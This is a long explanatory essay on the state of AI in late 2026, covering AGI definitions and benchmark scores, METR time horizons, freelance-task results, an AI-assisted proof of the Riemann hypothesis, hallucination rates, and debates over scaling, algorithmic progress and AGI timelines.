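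GPT-5's score of 57% doesn't show that it is a little over halfway to AGI, because points don't measure how hard the remaining abilities are to build. AI Frontiers' *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* nevertheless describes it as "roughly halfway to AGI". An average can also hide a missing ability. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a system that scored 90% but had no long-term memory would in effect have amnesia. If one instead multiplies the ten scores together and takes the tenth root, GPT-5 gets zero, because one of its scores is zero. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) proposes an alternative score for a similar reason.

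The score for each ability is also capped. GPT-5 already had full marks in mathematics, so a later model that proves a famous conjecture gets no further credit, but a model that can't move a mouse quickly loses a point. This makes sense if the aim is to describe a typical educated mind, but the score can stay the same while a system changes a great deal.

GPT-5 is more than a year old, and some of its zero scores look out of date for newer models. GPT-6 Astra, for example, works out the unstated rules of ARC's games, and some models now rarely invent facts. A current model would probably score well above 57%, but how far above depends on what the grader counts as memory. Models can now save notes and search records of past work. Hendrycks and colleagues call such methods "capability contortions", which use a strength to compensate for a weakness, and suggest that a real long-term memory might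 keep adjusting the model's weights. A grader who cares only about what the system can recall a week later might still give it the points.

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which compares definitions of AGI, finds a similar gap in the definition, which doesn't state whether a system has to use its abilities unprompted. The paper also points out that psychologists with no stake in AI developed the theory of human abilities, but they did not choose the tests and weights. Google DeepMind has since published its own list of ten abilities, and Google's *Measuring progress toward AGI* invites outside researchers to help build the tests.

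### How long a task can AI complete?

Psychological tests take minutes, while most jobs consist of longer tasks. METR's time horizon is an attempt to measure how long a task AI can handle. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, the group first pays skilled professionals to do each task and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs an AI agent on each task six times and fits a curve to the results. If a task takes people time $t$, the curve has the form

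$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

where $\beta$ sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When $t = h$, the chance of success is one half, so $h$ is the 50% time horizon. It measures how difficult a task the agent can complete, and has nothing to do with how long the agent runs. Agents usually finish several times faster than people.

The horizon was about an hour in March 2025. By May 2026 METR was warning that its tasks were too short to measure horizons above 16 hours reliably, so it added harder ones. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reports horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on new tasks with checkable answers. It finds that horizons double about every 3.6 months, or increase roughly tenfold each year.

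Half is a low success rate for most purposes. If $\beta$ were 1, an agent with a 27-hour horizon would succeed 80% of the time on tasks of just under 7 hours, and 99% of the time only on tasks of about 16 minutes. These figures are only illustrative, because METR doesn't publish 99% horizons and says it would need many more short tasks to estimate them. Failures are also concentrated in certain tasks. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, and on tasks of about that length it always succeeded at a third, always failed at another third, and was inconsistent on the rest. A commenter on Marcus's *Misplaced panic over AI progress* points out that a 50% success rate is very useful to a developer who checks the output, but a disaster if the output goes straight to a customer.

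The trend is more certain than the individual horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked the analysis to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 27-hour horizon could be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours.

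Increasing the time horizon by the same factor isn't always equally hard, either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI systems from 228 tasks and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally difficult for AI. Extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Outside that range, difficulty rises fairly steadily with the logarithm of the time a task takes a human, so the finding is a better reason to distrust the early part of the trend than the recent part.

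METR's tasks mostly involve software, machine learning and cybersecurity. They come with complete instructions, and a program can score the results. METR compares its human testers to new hires or freelancers, who know nothing about the project beforehand. An employee who already knows the project would often finish sooner, so a 27-hour horizon doesn't mean an agent can do three days of that employee's work.

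For this reason METR's November update also includes tasks that call for judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Still, METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. In an earlier assessment, METR (2026) similarly described Claude Mythos 5.2 as a substantial step up on checkable tasks but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research.

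Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that the gap between tests and real work is enormous. He compares estimates of models' time horizons at 80% reliability, extrapolated from their scores on a general index, with data on the tasks that staff at OpenAI and Google give their own models. The estimates are 33 times the horizon at OpenAI and 41 times the horizon at Google. Part of this gap probably comes from the method of comparison, because the estimates are extrapolations and the companies' staff already know their projects. But OpenAI reports that its models do worse on its employees' real tasks than on METR's original ones, so there is little doubt about the direction of the gap.

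### Freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index, which Mantas Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, gives AI agents projects that clients had paid freelancers to do, in fields such as architecture, animation and game development. The agent gets the client's brief and files, and people compare its work with the freelancer's. The score is the share of projects on which they judge the agent's work to be at least as good.

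| Agent | Projects done at least as well as the freelancer |
|---|---|
| Best agent, October 2025 | 2.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | About 21% |
| GPT-6 Astra | About 21% |
| Claude Fable 5.2, November 2026 | 41.3% |

The last three figures come from Anthropic's November 2026 announcement, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. The best score has risen more than sixteenfold in 13 months. The index is harder to prepare for than a multiple-choice exam, because the projects differ widely and a person has to judge whether the result is acceptable.

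If agents and freelancers were equally good, and people could always tell whose work was better, each would win about half the time, so a score of 41.3% is not far from the level of a typical freelancer who wins such jobs. But the score is an average over very different projects, and a client who hired the agent would still get worse work more often than not. The index also leaves out work that involves talking to the client, managing a team, or building on months in the same job.

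In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI, where she works. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, not even the two that score highest on its index of AI capabilities. One organisation's tasks are a small sample, but the result fits METR's findings on judgement and OpenAI's findings on tasks from its own staff.

### The Riemann hypothesis

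In mathematics, AI now does things that almost no human can. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. Bernhard Riemann proposed the hypothesis in 1859, and many mathematicians considered it the most important open problem in their field.

The hypothesis concerns how regularly the prime numbers occur. Let $N(x)$ be the number of primes up to $x$. A standard formula, the logarithmic integral $\text{li}(x)$, estimates this number, and the hypothesis implies that the estimate is never far off:

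$$|N(x) - \text{li}(x)| < \frac{\sqrt{x}\,\ln x}{8\pi} \quad \text{for } x \ge 2657$$

For example, there are about 37.6 billion primes below a trillion, and the hypothesis guarantees that the estimate is within about 1.1 million of the true number. Mathematicians had checked many individual cases by computer, but a proof has to cover every $x$.

The proof ran to 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step. Lean's community certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, and a version of 76,000 lines followed on November 25. *Why would you ruin your career?*, a Live Science article from September, describes another success, in which about 10,000 OpenAI agents took 88 hours to solve the Navier–Stokes problem of whether the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds. In October, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture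 about how sharply waves can focus, as the company reports in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*.

These results show that deep learning can do more than rearrange what people already know, since nobody had these proofs to copy. They are weaker evidence of generality because mathematics, like the ARC games, gives clearer feedback than most jobs, and an agent can try thousands of approaches using only computing time. People also chose the problems. Alpöge guided the approach to the Riemann hypothesis, although by his account "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

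In September, twenty-five winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest awards in mathematics, raised a different concern in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accept that AI can now solve major problems, but say that solving them is only a proxy for understanding, which is the real goal. A list of solved problems doesn't show whether a model can tell which questions are worth asking, or explain an idea so that others can build on it.

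### Guessing

Models that can prove theorems still state things that aren't true. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, measures this with a set of factual questions called AA-Omniscience. A model can answer a question correctly, answer it wrongly, or admit that it doesn't know. The firm's "hallucination rate" leaves out the correct answers:

$$\text{rate} = \frac{\text{wrong answers}}{\text{wrong answers} + \text{questions the model declined}}$$

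| Model (autumn 2026) | Rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra, maximum effort | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, maximum effort | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, high effort | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4% |

The figure for Astra comes from the firm's November post, *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, and the others from *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*, published in October. The rate covers only the questions a model didn't answer correctly, so 59% doesn't mean that 59% of Astra's answers are wrong. If a model answered 80 of 100 questions correctly and guessed wrongly on 59% of the other 20, it would give about 12 wrong answers. A model that answered nothing would have a rate of zero, so the measure makes sense only alongside the number of correct answers.

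Leading models invent facts at rates ranging from 4% to 59%. So wide a range suggests that the problem isn't an unavoidable result of learning to predict text, that developers can train a model to answer "I don't know", and that some have put more weight on this than others. But a person who has solved a hard problem can usually tell whether they also know the capital of a small country, while current models that solve hard problems don't reliably detect the limits of their knowledge.

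This unevenness also makes it risky to infer a general ability from a test. Kearns borrows the psychologists' term "construct validity" for whether a test measures the ability it is named after. A person who does well on a hard mathematics exam can nearly always do the easier mathematics that a job requires, and usually knows when to ask for help. Employers rely on these links, which may not hold for a model.

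### Has AGI arrived?

Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, wrote on September 6, 2026, that "AGI has arrived", crediting GPT-6 Astra. The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) notes that OpenAI's chief scientist called for extreme caution and voluntary slowdowns the same day. Huang had made a similar claim in March, when Fortune's *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang says ‘We’ve achieved AGI.’* (2026) reported that there was no agreement on what the term meant. TechSpot points out that his grounds have changed since March, when he cited the popularity of AI agents such as OpenClaw, and adds that both times he sounded as if he was trying to sell chips. His commercial interest is a reason to look for better evidence, but it doesn't make him wrong. Andrew Gordon Wilson, a machine-learning researcher at New York University, had also said in July that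 general intelligence was here.

Gary Marcus denies it. He is also one of the authors of *A Definition of AGI*, so his standard is a matter of record. The two sides could agree on every score above and still disagree, because they are applying different definitions:

| Definition | Do the systems of December 2026 meet it? |
|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues, level 1: as good as an unskilled person at most cognitive tasks | Yes, and by their account ChatGPT did in 2023 |
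| Morris and colleagues, level 2: as good as the median skilled adult at most cognitive tasks | Arguable, since models are far above this in mathematics and below it in some work that needs judgement |
| ARC Prize: able to acquire any human skill as efficiently as a person | For small games, yes; for whole jobs, nobody has shown it |
| Hendrycks and colleagues: a well-educated adult's level in all ten abilities | Probably not, and certainly not if saved notes don't count as memory |
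| OpenAI's charter: better than people at most economically valuable work | No |

OpenAI and Microsoft have reportedly used another definition, an AI that can generate $100 billion in profit. Hendrycks and colleagues reject this one because a narrow technology can also earn billions, as the iPhone did.

So whether AGI "has arrived" depends largely on the threshold one chooses, and Huang's announcement is hard to evaluate because he didn't specify one. Some of the dispute is about facts, though, such as whether Marcus is right that models will struggle with open-ended tasks. So far the evidence from Epoch AI, METR and OpenAI mostly supports him, because models do worse on tasks that lack complete instructions and a clear test of success. But his case would have been much stronger a year earlier, when the best agent matched freelancers on one project in forty.

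## Was it scaling alone that produced these abilities?

An AlexNet enlarged a billionfold would still only label photographs. To get from there to systems that prove theorems and do freelance work, developers increased training compute about a billionfold, but they also changed what networks learn from, how they train, and what they can do while answering. Someone who says that scaling worked, or that it failed, could therefore mean any of three claims:

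1. Scaling alone is enough. Developers can keep the architecture and training method, and general intelligence will come from larger models, more data and more compute.
2. Deep learning is enough, provided researchers keep improving its methods.
3. Deep learning is not enough, and general intelligence also needs something outside it, such as explicit rules and symbols.

Gwern's strong scaling hypothesis is close to the first claim. Sutton assumes something like the second in his work on continual learning, and Marcus defends the third.

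### What researchers added after AlexNet

| Addition | What it does |
|---|---|
| Attention and the transformer | Lets a network relate any word to any other, and trains efficiently at very large sizes |
| Text prediction at scale | Turns almost any text into training examples, with no need for human labels |
| Training on human preferences | Makes a model follow instructions instead of merely continuing the text |
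| Reinforcement learning on checkable answers | Rewards reasoning that reaches the right result |
| Longer reasoning at answer time | Spends more computation on harder questions |
| Tools and teams of agents | Add exact calculation, search, saved notes and division of labour |

A model that has only learned to predict text may answer a question with more questions, because lists of questions are common on the web. To change this, developers ask people to compare pairs of answers. Another network, the reward model, learns to give each answer a score $r$ that predicts their choices:

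$$P(\text{people prefer A to B}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

If one answer scores 2 points higher than another, people should prefer it about 88% of the time. Developers then train the language model to write answers that score well. For following instructions, this training helped more than a hundredfold increase in size. OpenAI reported in 2022 that people preferred answers from a model with 1.3 billion parameters, trained this way, to those from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

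People are poor judges of long proofs and programs, but a computer can often check the result. Suppose a model writes eight solutions to a problem and two are right. If a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, the average reward is 0.25. In a simple version of the method, training makes every token of the two correct solutions more likely, in proportion to their 0.75 lead over the average, and every token of the other six slightly less likely. Over many problems, the model learns useful habits such as checking a result or abandoning an approach that isn't working.

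Reinforcement learning only works if the model sometimes succeeds. At a success rate of 1%, a hundred attempts have a 63% chance of including a correct one. At a rate of one in 100,000, the chance is 0.1%, and the model has almost nothing to learn from. Better text prediction makes reinforcement learning more productive by raising the success rate. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) similarly writes that pretraining gives a model knowledge, later training lets it access that knowledge, and the software around it lets it apply the knowledge. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, gives pretraining even more of the credit. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), he writes that the various methods of modern AI are mostly "harnessing" the intelligence that comes from training a predictor.

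More computation at answer time can also help, but reported gains may exaggerate how much. Emadi points out that many studies count a question as solved if any attempt is correct, and that some use the answer key to choose among attempts. A model that solves a problem in 30% of attempts will solve it at least once in ten independent attempts 97% of the time, but a user who receives one answer benefits only if something can pick out the right one. A reliable checker can do this, which partly explains why extra attempts have been so productive in mathematics.

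Liao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that general intelligence requires teams of agents. A single model has to minimise its average error over all tasks, so when two tasks pull its weights in different directions, the resulting weights are ideal for neither. A system that passes each task to a specialist avoids this problem. Their proof assumes that the single model can't exploit the division into tasks and that the system almost always chooses the right specialist. The first assumption is doubtful for large networks, which can use different weights for different inputs. Also, the agents in today's teams are usually copies of one general model.

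### Equal prediction, unequal ability

If better prediction explained everything, models with the same pretraining loss should be about equally capable. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, provides a test. Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 work on scaling laws and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, compared losses with scores on the AECI, an Anthropic index that combines many tests of ability. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) gives these figures for OpenAI's models:

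| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5's loss was 0.028 lower than GPT-4o's, and it scored 10 points higher. The reasoning model o3's loss was only 0.002 lower than GPT-4o's, but it scored 22 points higher. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of that gain to reinforcement learning. Anthropic's models show a smaller effect of the same kind. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140. *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (Radar Digital, 2026) reports that the test settings varied between models, so small differences in score mean little, but a 22-point gap is harder to attribute to the settings.

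Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on its capability index began rising 90% faster in April 2024, roughly when reasoning models and reinforcement learning were becoming important. The training compute of leading language models had been growing at a roughly constant rate since 2020, so compute alone doesn't explain the acceleration.

The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, in a recent comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, adds that the 2024 acceleration came from OpenAI's models. Anthropic's models sped up by a similar amount, to roughly twice their earlier pace, but not until late 2025. One explanation is that both companies got the same boost from large-scale reinforcement learning, about a year apart. Others credit Anthropic's acceleration to coding agents that help its researchers, and the public scores aren't enough to determine which explanation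 is right.

Scaling alone was not enough to produce the abilities that systems have now. A supporter of scaling can correctly reply that reinforcement learning also improves with more compute, but someone had to introduce it first. New methods give developers new things to scale, which is different from only making the methods of 2020 larger.

### The pretraining acceleration of 2026

Until this year, OpenAI's progress seemed to come from work other than pretraining. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that OpenAI's published losses barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three years apart. He concludes that, apart from the larger GPT-4.5, the company's gains in that period came almost entirely from later training and reasoning.

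Then the loss began to fall quickly. OpenAI measures it on a fixed sample of its own code that the models haven't trained on. The figures below come from overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). The last column converts each loss into the probability, $e^{-\text{loss}}$, that a model typically gives the correct next token.

| Model | Loss | Typical probability |
|---|---|---|
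| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| Model that began producing major results in mathematics | 0.76 | 47% |
| Range where Pachocki expects further transformative abilities | 0.68–0.70 | About 50% |

Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to this record in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, a METR analysis. The loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. Getting from GPT-4's loss to 0.76 would have taken almost seven years at the earlier rate, but takes one at the later rate. Radar Digital reports that METR's range for the acceleration is four to ten times, and that measures of what the models can do did not speed up nearly as much.

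gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, offers an unexciting explanation that deserves to be taken seriously. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. When it solved the problem, around March 2026, it could apply two years of accumulated research at once and use computing power that had been waiting for a working method. If so, much of the acceleration is catching up, and the slope won't last.

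Part of the curve's shape could also come from the measurement. Mowshowitz reports a concern that the figures may not correct for a change OpenAI made, starting with GPT-4o, in how its models split text into tokens. The newer tokens are longer on average, and longer tokens are harder to predict, so an uncorrected graph would understate the progress made after GPT-4. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the graph's shape is an artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this, though OpenAI admits that its sample of code is small.

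Raschka would like to see the same losses plotted against training compute instead of dates. That graph, which OpenAI hasn't published, would come much closer to answering the question, because a change of method would shift the curve, while scaling alone would only move OpenAI further along it. For now, the acceleration shows that pretraining still had room to improve, contrary to what some critics had concluded from the flat years, but it doesn't show whether size or method was responsible.

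### Dividing the credit

Researchers who try to divide the credit between compute and methods usually ask how much less compute a given level of ability needs each year. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, by Ho and colleagues (December 2025), first has to define a level of ability that applies to models several years apart. No single test will do, because old models fail the hard ones and new models get full marks on the easy ones. The method gives each model a capability $C$ and each test a difficulty $D$ and a steepness $\alpha$, and fits them all together so that

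$$\text{score} \approx \frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha(C-D)}}$$

AI models can be compared on one capability scale because they have taken overlapping sets of tests. Ho and colleagues combine this scale with data on training compute and estimate that the compute needed to reach the same capability falls to about a sixth each year.

Suppose methods improve sixfold a year while compute grows fourfold. Together they are worth $6 \times 4 = 24$ times as much compute with the old methods. Because the two factors multiply, one divides the credit using logarithms:

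$$\frac{\ln 6}{\ln 6 + \ln 4} = \frac{1.79}{3.18} \approx 56\%$$

So methods supply 56% of the growth and compute 44%. Other estimates of progress in methods give different shares:

| Estimate | Yearly gain from methods | Methods' share, if compute grows fourfold |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues (2024), for 2012–2023 | 3× | 44% |
| Ho and colleagues (2025) | 6× | 56% |
| MIRI, low | 16× | 67% |
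| MIRI, high | 60× | 75% |

The 2024 study *Algorithmic progress in language models* likewise found that compute had contributed more than algorithms. The highest estimates of algorithmic progress come from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), published by MIRI, a research institute concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. The essay covers 2023 to 2025 and includes training after pretraining. A commenter on the forum version objected that the result depends on a few models, such as Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, whose developers used enormous amounts of compute to make up for inefficient methods, so almost any successor would look like a breakthrough in efficiency. The objection seems right for measuring progress at the frontier of efficiency. But even a twentyfold disagreement about the yearly gain changes algorithms' share of the progress only from 44% to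 75%, and neither factor is negligible on any of these estimates.

Kaplan thinks algorithmic progress has dominated in recent years. His best evidence is that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. That is at most about a fifth of Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, released in 2025. According to backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, the Claude figure includes reinforcement learning, although a reply there points out that Anthropic's largest models may still exceed 10<sup>26</sup> operations.

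The "methods" in these estimates include better data as well as better designs. *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) separated the two by training small models on every combination of the public designs and public datasets from 2019 to 2025. Better data cut the compute needed by a factor of 12, and better designs by a factor of 3.7. The datasets had grown, but developers had also learned to filter them, for example with a classifier trained to recognise pages that improve a model.

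Together, these gains multiply to about 44 times over six years, or 1.9 times a year, far less than sixfold. The experiment left out reinforcement learning. Its largest runs used 10<sup>19</sup> operations, a ten-millionth of Kaplan's figure, and the size of the runs matters a great deal.

### Why compute and methods are hard to separate

Some inventions help more in larger networks. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) compared transformers with LSTMs, the recurrent networks that language researchers commonly used before 2017. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a transformer to reach a fairly high loss, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. At the scale of training in 2017, the gap was about 77 times. Changing the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes, gave about the same benefit at every size. So no single number describes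 how much the transformer contributed, because most of its benefit appeared only when developers enlarged it.

Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, uses invented numbers to show how this affects the accounting. A company trains a model with 10<sup>25</sup> operations in 2025 and another, with better methods, using three times as much in 2026. Matching the new model with the old methods would take 10<sup>26</sup>, so the total improvement is tenfold. At the 2025 level of compute, though, the new methods are worth only a 2.5-fold increase. The credit then depends on which change one counts first:

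| Counted first | Credit to compute | Credit to methods | Methods' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | 3× | 3.3× | 52% |
| Methods | 4× | 2.5× | 40% |

Both rows describe the same two models. Erdil and Besiroglu averaged over such orders in their study of image recognition. That is fair, but an average can't show what would have happened if one of the factors had stopped growing.

Researchers also need compute to run the experiments that lead to better methods. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) includes this effect in its forecasts, so slower growth in compute also slows algorithmic progress. Kaplan gives algorithms a lot of credit, but he still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. If algorithmic progress does depend on compute in this way, the loss from removing the growth in compute would be much larger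 than the 44% in the worked example.

The accounts can also credit compute with progress that came from better methods. Keeping hundreds of thousands of chips busy on one training run takes constant invention. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* points out that if a company uses the same fraction of its chips' capacity as last year, but on a larger run, the accounts record growth in compute and no progress in methods. Patel and Han similarly think that the main value of new designs was to make larger training runs possible, since networks tend to become unstable or run out of memory as they grow. The 56% is a reasonable summary of recent growth rates, but a poor guide to what compute or methods could have achieved alone.

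### Does using Lean make a system neurosymbolic?

The history so far supports the claim that deep learning can achieve a great deal as its methods improve. Marcus disputes this account, arguing that the best current systems are already neurosymbolic because they use code interpreters and proof checkers, which are ordinary symbolic programs. He is right if the term covers any system that joins neural networks to explicit symbols, rules or programs. One can reply that the network learned to use these tools and still does the searching, so the tools are no more part of its intelligence than a calculator is part of an accountant's.

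Mathematics is a good place to test this, because the division of labour between a model and Lean is unusually clear. Take the theorem that the sum of two even numbers is even. In Lean, a number is even if it equals some number added to itself. Given $a = m + m$ and $b = n + n$, whoever writes the proof has to supply a number that gives $a + b$ when added to itself. The right choice is $m + n$, and Lean can confirm it:

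$$(m+m)+(n+n) = (m+n)+(m+n)$$

If the writer proposes $m \times n$ instead, Lean rejects the proof. Lean has procedures for routine steps, such as rearranging this sum, but in a long proof the writer must decide which intermediate results to prove and how.

In the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, Claude and Levent Alpöge made those decisions. *No. 035* (Torres, 2026) lists what Lean's community checked: that the formal statement matches the real hypothesis, that the code compiles, that it proves that statement, and that it doesn't exploit a bug in Lean. All four checks concern the proof's correctness rather than how to find it. Lean had been available for years, but nobody had used it to prove the hypothesis.

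Models can also do difficult mathematics without a proof checker. In 2024, Google DeepMind solved four of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad with systems that relied on symbolic software, including the proof checker Lean. In 2025, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems in ordinary language, without a proof checker. The problems differed between the two years, but it is hard to argue that symbolic software did most of the reasoning in 2024.

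Lean becomes much more important as proofs get longer. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that a written version of the original proof would be about 60,000 pages long. If one page in a thousand contained a mistake, there would be about 60 mistakes, and no human referee could be expected to find them all. A checker also provides rewards during training, as it did for AlphaProof. This is the best argument for Marcus's reading, since a symbolic program can give networks a dependable test of whether their output is correct, which they otherwise lack.

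People also provided some of what was missing. Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude*, emphasises that Alpöge guided the work for months, and thinks current AI could not have done it alone. That is probably true of this proof, but not of new mathematics in general. OpenAI released 377 results in October, and Torres cites a *Quanta Magazine* report that most came from a single prompt. Needing an expert's guidance is good evidence that a system isn't yet generally intelligent, but it doesn't show that the missing part is symbolic.

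For most of his career, Marcus advocated building symbols and variables into the reasoning itself, which is more ambitious than giving a network a calculator. The hybrid of AlexNot's hand-written pattern-matchers and a neural network is closer to that idea than Claude with Lean is. If such hybrids began to beat networks that only use general-purpose tools, at similar cost and on tasks without a ready-made checker, that would be much stronger evidence for Marcus's view than Lean is.

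## If another breakthrough like AlexNet is needed, how long might it take?

Marcus thinks AI needs explicit symbols and rules, LeCun wants machines to learn from video, and Sutton wants them to keep learning after their release. If any of them is right about what is missing, general intelligence requires a method that nobody has yet made work at scale. How long that takes depends on how large the missing advance is and how often advances of that size arrive, so it won't necessarily take decades, though people often conclude that it will.

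### Prosaic AGI and biological anchors

In 2016 Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, discussed the possibility that AGI needs no such advance. He called it "prosaic AGI", meaning a system that can do what people do, built without any fundamentally new idea about how intelligence works. Developers could still improve its architecture and training, so the transformer and reasoning models probably both count as prosaic. Christiano put the chance of prosaic AGI above 10%, and thought that if it was possible at all, it could well arrive within 10 to 20 years. The idea interested him mainly because researchers already knew roughly what such a system would look like, so they could start working on its safety at once.

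If AGI is prosaic, one can try to forecast it from the growth of computing. Ajeya Cotra did this in 2020 for Open Philanthropy, a large charitable funder. She estimated how much training compute "transformative AI" would need, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Her estimates, called biological anchors, came from comparisons such as the computation a human brain performs, or the computation that all animal brains performed over the course of evolution. Suppose the AI needs $R$ operations with the methods of 2020, GPT-3 used $C$, and more compute and better algorithms together multiply effective compute by $g$ each year. Then

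$$\text{years to wait} = \frac{\log(R/C)}{\log g}$$

Cotra averaged over several anchors. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, she estimated a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), the blogger Scott Alexander looks back at the forecast. Cotra expected effective compute to grow about 3.6-fold a year, but by Epoch AI's figures it grew 10.7-fold. If $R$ is a trillion times $C$, the wait is 22 years at the first rate and 12 at the second. Cotra was close on spending and the price of computing. Her big error was expecting algorithms to improve by 30% a year, when they improved by about 200%.

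Cotra made that error by relying mainly on Hernandez and Brown's figures for the compute needed to match AlexNet, which imply that efficiency improved 1.7-fold each year. She then lowered the rate, partly because researchers can optimise for a single benchmark more easily than for transformative AI. But matching AlexNet had become an easy task, and methods have improved faster on hard ones. Tom Davidson's 2023 version of the model put AGI in 2043, but with Epoch AI's figures it gives 2030.

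Cotra didn't assume that AGI would be prosaic. Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy described her forecast as a soft upper limit, because by the time a developer can afford the brute-force method, someone may already have found a cheaper one. On this reading, a new breakthrough would make AGI arrive sooner, but the limit holds only if the brute-force method works.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, another AI safety researcher, doubted that it would. His *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021) treats the date of AGI as depending on three things, of which only the first appears on a graph: how much computing is available, how much people know about building minds, and how much computing a mind needs at each level of knowledge. He compares Cotra's method to predicting AGI for the year when engineers can supply 20 watts, because a brain runs on 20 watts. If AGI arrived as late as 2040, he expected it to come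 from a method that nobody yet knew.

So far the methods have changed less than Yudkowsky expected. Alexander finds only one kink in the trends since 2020, at the arrival of reasoning models in 2024, and doesn't consider it a new paradigm. Yudkowsky thought an estimate of the 2050s was too late because researchers would find a better method first. The estimate now does look too late, but because deep learning itself improved so quickly.

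### The Lindy argument

In Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026), Alexander considers the possibility that deep learning will reach its limits. He dates modern deep learning to 2010 and the transformer to 2017, and applies Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that things tend to last about as long again as they already have.

The rule follows from assuming that the present is equally likely to fall at any point in an approach's lifetime. Suppose the approach has lasted $T$ years and a fraction $f$ of its life is over, so that its whole life is $T/f$ years. It will last at least $t$ more years if $f$ is no greater than $T/(T+t)$. Since $f$ is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1,

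$$P(\text{no successor within } t \text{ years}) = \frac{T}{T+t}$$

The chance falls to one half when $t = T$, so the median wait is $T$. The approach also has a one-in-four chance of being in the last quarter of its life, with at most $T/3$ years left. An advance as large as the transformer therefore has a 25% chance of arriving within 3 years and a 50% chance within 9. For one as large as deep learning, the corresponding waits are about 5 and 16 years. Alexander points out that 3 to 5 years is about how long people who expect LLMs to become AGI think it will take.

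The answer depends heavily on which landmark one chooses:

| The next advance must be as large as | Age in 2026 | 25% chance within | 50% chance within | Chance within ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning models (2024) | 2 years | 0.7 years | 2 years | 83% |
| The transformer (2017) | 9 | 3 | 9 | 53% |
| AlexNet (2012) | 14 | 4.7 | 14 | 42% |
| Deep learning, by Alexander's date (2010) | 16 | 5.3 | 16 | 38% |
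| LeNet-5 (1998) | 28 | 9.3 | 28 | 26% |
| The popularisation of backpropagation (1986) | 40 | 13 | 40 | 20% |
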